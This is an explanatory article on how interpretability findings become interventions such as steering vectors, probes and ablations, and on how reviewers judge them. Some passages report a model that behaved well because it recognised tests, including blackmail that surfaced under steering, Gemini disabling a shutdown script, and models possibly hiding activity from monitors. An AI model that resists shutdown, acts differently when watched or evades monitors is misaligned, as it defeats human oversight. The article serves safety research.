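# From mechanistic finding to deployable intervention: how interpretability methods are judged

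## What a mechanistic finding is and how it becomes an intervention

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The typical result is a mechanistic finding, a claim that ties some internal part of a model to something the model does. For example, a finding might be that one pattern of internal activity accompanies refusals, or that one component copies names from earlier in a text.

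Researchers often propose to use a finding while the model is running. If a pattern in the model's internal activity accompanies refusals, an engineer could strengthen it so that the model refuses more often, or measure it and send certain conversations to a second check. These are inference-time interventions, which leave the model's trained parameters (its weights) unchanged. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further. One form of fine-tuning, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA might learn a matrix B with 8 columns and a matrix A with 8 rows, and use W + BA in place of W. LoRA would then train about 65,000 numbers for this matrix, while full fine-tuning would train nearly 17 million.

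A sound finding does not guarantee a working intervention. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it influences a behaviour, and still be unable to control that behaviour reliably. The model may produce the same output in other ways, and an edit that works on one model may fail on another.

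### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering experiments, each activation has 1,600 numbers, and a person can't tell what they represent just by looking at them.

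A layer has two parts. Its attention heads, which run in parallel, bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each computes a vector and adds it to the total so far:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The equation leaves out some rescaling steps, as most papers do. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every possible next token. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory, because each part of the model can store information there for later parts to retrieve. Steering is easy to carry out because an engineer can add a vector to the sum, and the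 later layers will process it together with everything the model computed itself.

### What researchers find, and how

The simplest finding is a direction, a line through the space of activations along which some concept varies. The dot product of an activation with the direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can find a direction by comparing average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations.

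Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a probe for each attention head of LLaMA-7B, an openly available model, to separate true answers from false ones. They used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and held back a fifth for validation. Accuracy was no better than chance for many heads and reached 83.3% for the best one. The activations therefore carry information about truth, at least on this benchmark, but the result doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it answers. For this reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), rates probing as weak causal evidence.

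Using a direction also assumes that the model stores the concept along a straight line. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite concepts for which it fails. Even if one direction controls refusal, the model might also represent refusal in other places.

Individual neurons make poor units of analysis, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of "features", of which only a few are active at a time:

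a = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = a·W_dec + b_dec

The first line turns h into a list of feature strengths, a, typically 16 to 128 times as long as h; σ is a simple nonlinear function. The second line uses those strengths to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Each feature j has its own direction f_j, a row of W_dec. Researchers then hypothesise what the feature represents, for example by looking at which output tokens its direction promotes. If those are "Food" and "food", they label it a food feature. Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may play no causal role in the model, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small reconstruction errors can accumulate and move the model away from its normal behaviour.

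Other findings concern components. Some attention heads, known as induction heads, continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The head attends to what followed the first "Aunt" and makes "Sally" a more likely next word. Researchers can test this by ablating the head, replacing its output with zero or with its average over many texts, and measuring how far the probability of "Sally" drops. They can also patch the head by inserting the output it produced on a different text. Ablation gives evidence about whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and patching can help show whether the component's output is sufficient to produce it. Both provide much stronger evidence than a probe, but they take a lot of computation because each component requires its own run of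 the model.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually start with two inputs, one that elicits the behaviour and a minimally altered one that does not, then test or estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference. They keep only the connections that matter. One circuit in GPT-2-Medium, for instance, spans many layers and supports the completion "The official language of France is French". Zhang and colleagues note that the result depends on the inputs and the measure of success, so another team using different prompts could find a different circuit for the same behaviour.

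### From a finding to a steering vector

The most common way to turn a finding into an edit is the difference in means. The researcher collects a set of prompts D⁺ that bring out a behaviour and a set D⁻ that do not, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

w = (mean of h over D⁺) − (mean of h over D⁻)

The result w is a steering vector. During generation the engineer replaces each activation h at that layer with

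h′ = h + αw

where α is the steering strength. A positive α moves the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one moves it away.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. On three prompts that the model refuses, the activations are (4, 2), (5, 3) and (3, 4), with average (4, 3). On three prompts that it answers, they are (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2), with average (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, w = (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1). A new prompt gives the activation h = (1, 3). With α = 0.5, the steered activation is (1, 3) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (2.5, 3.5).

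The average refused prompt has a dot product with w of 4 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 15, and the average answered prompt has one of 5. Steering raised the new prompt's dot product from 6, close to the answered average, to 11, just past the midpoint of 10. But it also raised the second coordinate from 3 to 3.5. If the model uses that coordinate for something else, such as the politeness of its tone, then steering has changed the tone too. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and a steering vector usually shifts most of them.

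The formula does not specify the layer, the token positions or the strength, and researchers mostly choose these by trial. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added a vector for the topic of weddings at each layer of GPT-2-XL in turn. The effect peaked at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Li and colleagues say they have no theoretical argument for the best strength and found it by search. They also observed that steering harder toward truthfulness eventually makes answers less helpful.

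### Writing to activations and reading them

Engineers can control a model by changing its activations, through either steering or ablation. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set to zero the neurons that were active mainly for Chinese text, and the model then answered in English. Engineers can also clamp an SAE feature, which means holding its strength at a chosen value c whatever the input. Since the SAE's reconstruction is a sum, clamping feature j from a_j to c shifts the reconstruction by (c − a_j)f_j. This is steering along f_j with a strength that varies from token to token and is zero when the feature is already at c.

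The other use of a finding is to read activations without changing them. A probe computes a score, and if the score passes a threshold, the surrounding system refuses the request, passes the conversation to a slower and more careful check, or alerts a person. In the two-number example, a system with a threshold of 10 would ignore the new prompt, which scores 6. Google runs probes on Gemini to detect misuse. Reading activations can also inform people before a model's release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activations into ordinary text and used it in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The translations suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the team checked these cases with independent methods.

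Methods that edit a model need different evidence from methods that only read its internal state. An edit changes the model's computation on every input where it applies, including the great majority where nothing was wrong. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the edited part influences the behaviour, how much the edit changes that behaviour (efficacy), and what else it changes (specificity). Causal evidence matters much less for a probe, because the model need not use the information the probe detects, as long as the correlation holds on the inputs where the probe will be used. The reviewer needs to know how often the probe flags harmless cases (the false positive rate) and how often it misses harmful ones (the false negative rate). Acceptable rates depend on the response to a flag. A mistaken refusal fails a user who did nothing wrong, whereas an unnecessary second check uses some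 computing time. Methods that read a score first and edit only when it passes a limit have to meet both sets of requirements.

Each use also fails in its own way outside the laboratory. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often lose their effect on tasks related to, but different from, the ones that produced them, which suggests that the vectors capture surface patterns in the examples. They conclude that steering is more useful as a complement to other modifications than as a safety tool on its own. For monitoring, they worry that legitimate reasoning may look suspicious and that models may learn to hide the monitored activity.

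### Where the practice came from and who judges it

The present form of steering dates from 2023, but Turner and colleagues trace it to a 2020 system that used a classifier to adjust activations, and to a 2022 method that searched for each steering vector by gradient descent, a slow process of repeated small corrections. Two papers in 2023 greatly reduced the computation needed. Li and colleagues took the attention heads with the most accurate truth probes and shifted their outputs along the truthful direction at every generated token. This raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the scaled difference to the model's activations. The model then continued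 the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Later work averaged such differences over many examples to obtain a more stable direction, according to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026). From the start, the evidence for steering was mostly behavioural, and Li and colleagues did not claim to understand mechanistically what their edit did inside the model.

Three groups now judge this kind of work, and they want different things. Conference referees decide what the field publishes. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that they can accept a paper for a novel method with no demonstrated application. Attitudes may be shifting, at least among researchers who care about applications. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged the work as insufficiently actionable.

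The teams that decide what runs in a product must deal with an intervention's costs and errors, and some of the largest interpretability groups now pay more attention to those teams' concerns. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent.

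Outside evaluators are the newest of the three. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices, with access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams'. The plan is not specific to interpretability but would presumably cover any activation monitor the company relies on.

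## What reviewers ask of a finding before it counts as useful

Conference referees, product teams and outside evaluators have different aims, but they all must first work out exactly what the researchers claim. Papers often end by suggesting how a finding might help, but many of these suggestions are too vague for any experiment to refute.

### Restating the claim

Take an invented but typical example: "We found a direction for refusal, and steering along it can make language models safer." If steering helped on one request and did harm on a hundred others, the sentence would arguably still be true. To make it testable, a reviewer needs to know the component, the intervention, the behaviour, the inputs, the comparison and the cost. A restated claim might read:

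> Adding the refusal vector at layer 14, with strength 0.5, at every generated token raises the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 80% to at least 90%. It raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by at most one percentage point. The test requests were not used to build the vector. A system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests raises the refusal rate on them by less than the vector does.

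(A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation.) Each part of this claim can fail separately.

| Question | Answer in the restated claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Which component? | The refusal vector at layer 14 | A random vector of the same length works equally well |
| Which intervention? | Adding the vector with strength 0.5 at every generated token | Another team follows the recipe and sees no effect |
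| Which behaviour? | Refusing harmful requests | Replies open with an apology and then give the help anyway |
| On which inputs? | Requests that played no part in building the vector | Refusals rise only on requests worded like the original ones |
| Compared with what? | A system prompt | The prompt raises refusals as much or more |
| At what cost? | At most one point more refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmless requests rise by three points |

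Researchers should choose the limits of 90% and one point before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick whatever limits the method happens to meet. For a probe that triggers a safeguard, the claim would give the probe's threshold and the response it triggers instead of the steering strength, along with limits on the false positive and false negative rates.

### Concreteness and validation

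Orgad and colleagues think interpretability already has enough methods and mainly lacks shared criteria for success. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to do well on an established benchmark, but interpretability researchers have no agreed measure. They propose actionability as the criterion. Work is actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability.

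Orgad and colleagues place work on two axes. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe an action to take, and validation is how much evidence they have that the action helps. Their example of work low on both is a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which proposed that a model's MLPs work like a memory in which each entry pairs a pattern with information to add when that pattern appears. The paper recommended no particular action. Later researchers used the idea to build and test methods for editing individual facts in a model, so Orgad and colleagues rate those methods high on both axes. Concrete but untested proposals fall in between, such as some schemes for verifying scientific models so that people can trust their predictions. Orgad and colleagues give no example of high validation with low concreteness, presumably because researchers have to specify an action before they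 can test it.

The original sentence about refusal is neither concrete nor well validated. Restating it makes it concrete, but it remains poorly validated until someone runs the experiment.

Orgad and colleagues propose four criteria for findings that people use to change a model's outputs. One is comparative utility, the improvement over ordinary methods such as prompting or a small LoRA adapter. They complain that interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with one another, which can hide a serious weakness. For example, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. Another criterion is mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the components the researchers identify carry out the computation. If someone claims to have found the part that compares items when a model sorts a list, intervening on that part should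 reliably swap two chosen items in the output.

Generalisation means a finding holds across random seeds, reworded inputs, architectures and model sizes, without researchers having to rediscover it each time. How much generalisation to demand depends on the claim. A company that runs a single model could reasonably use a vector that works only on that model, though it would have to repeat the tests after every update. A researcher who claims to have found how language models in general represent refusal needs evidence from several models. Specificity means the component explains the behaviour better than the alternatives, and changing it leaves unrelated behaviour alone. For example, changing a neuron that specifically controls the sentiment of a review should alter the tone and preserve the facts.

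Orgad and colleagues also offer authors a checklist, which a reviewer can apply just as easily:

1. Define the problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who will act on the result, such as developers, practitioners or policymakers.
3. State the decision or intervention that the finding makes possible.
4. Where possible, carry it out and demonstrate the effect.
5. Test it in realistic settings, with large models and data that is not synthetic.
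6. Check that it beats standard baselines, generalises, leaves unrelated capabilities intact and gives its audience a useful explanation.

Neither the checklist nor the four criteria include the cost of running the intervention, which a product team would need to know. They also don't specify how large an improvement must be to justify the extra complexity.

### Judging the explanation as well as the result

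An intervention can work even if researchers are wrong about why it works, so Barez and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating the mechanistic claim itself. They worry that researchers often report selected examples and leave out failures, and that the field rewards persuasive explanations that may not be accurate. They apply the framework's five dimensions differently to different methods.

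| Dimension | What it measures | For a steering vector | For a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether estimates of a component's importance match its real effect | Predicted effects agree with observed ones | Importance according to the probe agrees with the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the finding accounts for | Covers all the relevant behaviours | Covers the target concepts on different kinds of data |
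| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that should not matter | Holds across strengths, seeds and rewordings | Holds across seeds and samples of training data |
| Causal validity | Whether the component is necessary, sufficient and specific | Changes the behaviour without side effects | Interventions along the probe's direction have the expected effects |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Researchers can explain what the source prompts have in common and have looked for confounding factors | The same, for the probe's training texts |

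Barez and colleagues suggest formulas for each dimension. One of the formulas for stability is

sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

where the results come from different settings that a researcher might reasonably have chosen. Suppose that steering at three neighbouring layers gives refusal rates of 60%, 75% and 90%. The sensitivity is (90 − 60) / 75 = 0.4. With rates of 74%, 75% and 76%, it would be about 0.03. A paper that reported only the 90% would hide the difference between these two cases.

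One measure of a finding's usefulness is behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which intervening on the component has an effect of at least τ. Suppose that ablating a component lowers the probability of refusal by 0.02, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.50 on four requests. Coverage is 75% if τ is 0.05, and 50% if τ is 0.1. The formula also ignores the sign of the effect, so a request on which ablation made refusal more likely by at least τ would count as covered too. A reviewer should therefore ask for the individual effects as well as the coverage.

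Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds like τ may have no theoretical basis and will need calibrating against data. They also note that other metrics might suit some cases better, that a method's score may depend on the task, and that measuring all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies. Human interpretability is especially resource-intensive to measure because it requires experiments with people. Barez and colleagues offer the framework as a starting point for standardisation.

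Under their five-step protocol, researchers define the model, layers, behaviour and success criteria; choose baselines; apply the method with different seeds and settings; measure all five dimensions; and report everything, including failures. Their example baselines are random directions, individual neurons, principal components (the main directions along which activations vary) and supervised probes. These help to show whether a finding is real, but none is a prompt or a fine-tuned model, so a steering vector could beat them all and still work less well than a sentence of instructions. A reviewer deciding whether to use the vector should add the comparisons that Orgad and colleagues want.

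Barez and colleagues hold that a strong method should do well on all five dimensions. That seems right for a claim to understand a mechanism, but some uses require less. A probe that detects misuse can rely on a correlation, so its reviewer could reasonably focus less on causal validity and more on whether the probe works on different kinds of data.

### Proxy tasks and empirical feedback

Google DeepMind's interpretability team puts less weight on a full explanation. Its researchers start from a "North Star", their term for an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well. The goal usually concerns future models, so they can rarely study it directly. Instead, they choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. They judge a proxy by whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress on the North Star.

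The team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

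This result was useful for an audit, even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. But steering might also have caused some of the bad behaviour as a side effect, and the DeepMind team describes ruling this out as a core difficulty. The team adds that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to commit blackmail, one of the behaviours under study. The 8% therefore probably depends in part on which vector the researchers used.

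DeepMind's researchers adopted proxy tasks after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. They had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more by testing predictions. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They cut back their SAE research as a result, though they still consider SAEs valuable for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

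They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer environment and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. A reviewer assessing a steering vector against shutdown resistance in this setting should therefore ask how it compares with the clarified prompt.

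For exploratory work, the DeepMind team wants a final check that does not rely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, a researcher might claim that an SAE feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent awareness of being tested. The team would be more convinced by evidence that steering with a vector built from test-related prompts increases blackmail. A reader can verify that change in behaviour without accepting the researcher's interpretation of the feature.

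Proxy tasks can also mislead. The DeepMind team warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimise for it. A lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly sympathetic review, treats this as the main risk of the approach. The DeepMind team recommends continuing to look for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and testing on different data.

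### The case for curiosity

Not everyone wants practical usefulness to guide the field. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the DeepMind team with a story about Venetian glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were putting their skill to practical use by making lenses for spectacles. Galileo made a telescope with Murano glass and showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal distant ships, which had clear military value. Then he pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

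Bau believes interpretability is at a similar point. AI gives researchers a second example of a thinking system, and they can inspect every calculation inside it. Bau wants them to study what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no foreseeable use. One reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long worked on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed, edited the essay and accepted that some questions matter more than others.

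Bau chose a famous success in Galileo, so the story can't show how often curiosity leads to useful results. The DeepMind team's own post has a more relevant example. One of Lindsey's projects began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and continued for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to the assistant persona. They then turned to practical tests, such as whether holding the model near the assistant end of that direction would make it harder to manipulate, which led to activation capping. The DeepMind team normally aims for a clear signal within two weeks, and it thinks this project might have failed if the researchers had insisted on a proxy task from the start. It attributes their success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers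 lack.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected more broadly that it is nearly impossible to explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree with Bau and want the field to track actionability without requiring it of every paper.

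The dispute is mostly about which research to fund and publish, and has much less bearing on whether to use a particular intervention. A reviewer could agree with Bau completely, recommend an exploratory paper for publication, and still reject a closing claim that an untested steering vector is a safety measure.

### Specifying the decision

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman agrees that interpretability should be useful but finds the guidance from DeepMind and from Orgad and colleagues too loose. If researchers choose a "concrete task" informally and get a poor result, they can't tell whether the method failed, the task was too hard, or the participants misunderstood the scoring.

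To apply decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, researchers must specify each part of the task. Hullman's example is an auditor who has to judge whether a developer trained a model on toxic comments. The state is whether the developer did so, and the possible actions are to flag the model or not. The signal is the information the auditor sees, which consists of a prompt, the model's continuation, and a list of active SAE features with their labels. The scoring rule gives one point for a correct decision and none for a mistake. An information model describes how often each combination of signal and state occurs.

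Researchers can then calculate the most that the signal could help. They compare the best expected score of someone who sees the signal with that of someone who knows only how common each state is. Suppose 90% of the models are clean, so an auditor who never flags anything is right 90% of the time. If a perfectly rational auditor who used the signal would be right 92% of the time, no participant can be expected to gain more than two percentage points from it. A study that found no benefit from SAE explanations on this task would therefore provide very little evidence about SAEs.

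Hullman goes further and argues that changing the explanation method doesn't change this ceiling, because an explanation only repackages information already in the model's inputs and outputs. The argument holds if the auditor could in principle derive the explanation from what they already see. It is harder to apply to the toxic-training example. Two models might write the same continuation but have different activations, so an explanation based on the activations could add information that isn't in the text. Researchers who read a model's internal state usually hope for this extra information, so they should calculate the ceiling with and without it.

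Some evidence supports her complaint about badly specified studies. Hullman and her coauthors (2025) examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to identify biased behaviour in people. Only 10 gave participants enough information to support the claim in at least one condition. A user study of SAE explanations could easily have the same flaw, though none of the 39 studies was about mechanistic interpretability.

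The approach also helps with interventions that run automatically. Suppose the restated refusal claim is true and 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. Steering then makes the model refuse 10 more harmful requests and up to 99 more harmless ones. If the developer considers answering a harmful request 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the benefit is 10 × 20 = 200 and the harm is at most 99, so steering is worthwhile. If only 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the vector is just as effective, but the benefit falls to 20 and the harm could be about 100, so steering may do more harm than good. A reviewer therefore needs to know how common harmful requests are and how the developer weighs the two kinds of mistake.

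### What referees ask for in practice

There is little systematic evidence about what referees ask of steering papers. The best available figure comes from the 2025 workshop on actionability, where 21.8% of submissions drew at least one complaint about actionability. It is hard to generalise from this because the workshop's referees were probably more alert to the issue than most, while its authors had more reason than usual to stress applications. The figure also does not show whether the complaints affected acceptance.

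In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) computed the difference in activations between inputs with and without an instruction, then used it to make models comply with requirements such as a particular output format. Wang (2024) reviewed the paper on Qeios, an open reviewing platform, and found the method straightforward and the results supportive. But the gain on Gemma 9B was marginal compared with the gain on the smaller Gemma 2B, and Wang asked whether this meant the method would be limited on more capable models. Wang also asked for a clearer account of what was new. Of the six weaknesses Wang listed, two concerned the formatting of equations and figures, and none concerned side effects or a comparison with a simpler method.

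The paper later appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The Qeios review was separate from ICLR's review process, so it doesn't show what the ICLR referees wanted, and one report can't represent referees in general.

Reviewers could also ask steering researchers for results on at least one dataset that a different team built. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that researchers train and evaluate most steering methods on datasets specific to the method, where the methods perform well, and often omit common benchmarks and the datasets from earlier work.

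## Testing whether the finding causes the behaviour

Once a claim is precise, a reviewer can check whether the component influences the behaviour. Researchers usually start from a correlation, such as an accurate probe or a difference in average activations. To find out whether the component causes the behaviour, they have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Why a readable property may go unused

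Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the later layers use only the first to determine whether the model refuses. In the researchers' prompts, harmful requests happen to be longer than harmless ones, and the second number tracks length. A probe trained on the second number alone would separate harmful requests from harmless ones quite well, but changing that number would not affect whether the model refuses.

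Real probes can have the same problem. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, trained probes on groups of attention heads in three openly available models. The probes identified the kind of task in a prompt, such as date arithmetic or comparing numbers, with 76% to 93% accuracy. Quirke then used control prompts that separate the task from surface features such as the text of the answer. Some of the strongest patterns in the heads' activations followed the surface features.

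Tools that translate activations into words need the same caution. One of them, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion step to an activation from a middle layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues point out that these tokens are at most information someone could recover from the activation, and that the model may not use them.

### Ablation, isolation and interchange

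To test whether a component is necessary, a researcher scores the model on the behaviour before and after ablating the component. To test whether it is sufficient, the researcher keeps the component and replaces all other activations with reference values. Barez and colleagues define the two measures as follows:

necessity = 1 − (score with the component ablated) / (score of the intact model)

sufficiency = (score with only the component active) / (score of the intact model)

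They recommend repeating both tests on random components of the same size. In this invented example, the score is the share of harmful requests the model refuses.

| Run | Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.80 | | |
| Component ablated | 0.20 | 1 − 0.20/0.80 | Necessity 0.75 |
| Random components of equal size ablated | 0.72 | 1 − 0.72/0.80 | Necessity 0.10 |
| Only the component active | 0.48 | 0.48/0.80 | Sufficiency 0.60 |

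The necessity of 0.75 means that the model loses three quarters of its refusals without the component, but it doesn't establish what the component does. The component might detect harm, or it might do something more basic, such as keeping the text coherent. If it keeps the text coherent, removing it would reduce refusals because the model would write gibberish.

The random ablation partly addresses this worry. Removing a random set of components of the same size eliminates only a tenth of the refusals, so general damage probably doesn't explain the rest of the loss. One random set is weak evidence, though, because some sets do far more harm than others. Quirke compared selected groups of heads with many random groups and found the selected ones unusual, but in several cases the damage from random groups also varied widely. A reviewer should ask for the full distribution of results across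 many random sets.

The sufficiency of 0.60 means the component can produce 60% of the refusals when the rest of the model supplies only reference values. The remaining 40% depend on information from elsewhere. The 0.60 figure also needs a random control, which the example lacks.

Necessity and sufficiency add up to 1.35 here, but they don't have to add up to 1. If two heads can each produce a refusal alone, ablating one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. If a refusal requires both heads, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. A low necessity score therefore doesn't rule out a component as a cause of the behaviour, particularly since later layers sometimes compensate for an ablation. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by ablation needs a component with high necessity, while one who wants to induce it should care more about sufficiency.

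The choice of reference value can distort both scores, and so can ignoring the chance level. A component may never output zero on real text, so ablating it to zero can do damage unrelated to the missing information. Replacing its output with an average over many texts usually does less of this damage. Chance level matters because a model that guesses on a two-option question is right half the time. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the model has lost the ability entirely, yet the formula gives a necessity of only 0.375. Subtracting 0.50 from both accuracies first gives the correct value of 1.

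Neither measure identifies the information in the component, but an interchange test comes closer. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The keys near the door" and records the component's activation at "keys". The researcher then runs the model on "The key near the door" and inserts that activation at "key". If the component carries grammatical number, "are" should now be a more likely next word than "is". As a control, inserting an activation from another singular noun should leave "is" more likely. The reverse swap, which inserts the activation from "key" at "keys", should make "is" more likely than "are".

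### Moving a state into a different prompt

Interchange becomes harder when the two prompts require different computations. Steering depends on a similar transfer, from the prompts used to build the vector to the prompts users write. Quirke designed a stress test around this problem.

The models were versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks came from five families: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke first looked for heads that met three easier conditions: ablating them mainly damaged one family of tasks, probes could identify the task from them, and restoring their original activations after an ablation repaired most of the damage in the same prompt. The full transfer test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family.

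The results for clock-time problems in Qwen looked promising. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which corresponds to cutting its probability to about 15% of the original value. The same ablation lowered the log-probability by at most 0.486 in any other problem family. Restoring the leading head's original activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied this head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209.

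As a control, Quirke copied the activation from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, and the corresponding score rose by 1.338. The copied activation had carried over general context from the other prompt, which raised the scores for several kinds of answer together. Without this control, the result would have looked like a transfer of addition.

Quirke's summary of representative results includes eight heads or groups of heads that met all three easier conditions, but none transferred a computation cleanly. Some copied activations did almost nothing, and others had no more effect than the controls. Quirke also added a vector to Qwen's residual stream that separated plus from minus in problems of the form (a ± b) × c. A probe could read it easily, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials in each direction. With that many trials, the true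 rate could still be as high as 10.9%.

A negative result like this could also mean the test is too weak, so Quirke tried it on states that other evidence showed to be present. In Qwen, a vector built from examples of a comparison task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt asked for the opposite, the same vector never worked. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, a vector did override the prompt, raising the share of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random vector. That happened in only one of three training runs, because the other two never formed a compact state to move.

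Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that transferable states are absent. They could be in the MLPs or spread over many components. The difference between open and explicit prompts may be the most relevant result for steering. A refusal vector has to work even when a user has explicitly asked for something, and success on neutral prompts is poor evidence that it will.

### When the right answer comes by the wrong route

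An intervention can also work while misleading the researcher about why. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes max(0, x − 10), where x is one coordinate of the activation, and the neuron's output promotes refusals. On ordinary text x never exceeds 8, so the neuron always outputs zero. If a researcher adds 5 to x when x is 7, the neuron outputs 2 and the model may refuse. The researcher would naturally conclude that the model uses x to decide whether to refuse, although it never does so on ordinary text.

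Makelov, Lange and Nanda constructed such a case in 2023, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed how often such cases arise in practice. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows which successes in a real model are genuine. Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting the hidden pathways themselves.

Liu and Chen tested four models, ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject, or choose between "he" and "she". In each experiment, Liu and Chen added 24 artificial units, each with a threshold slightly above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so the units stayed inactive and the models' answers did not change. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions. After each successful intervention, they switched the planted units off. If the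 answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the planted units, which the model does not use on the test prompts.
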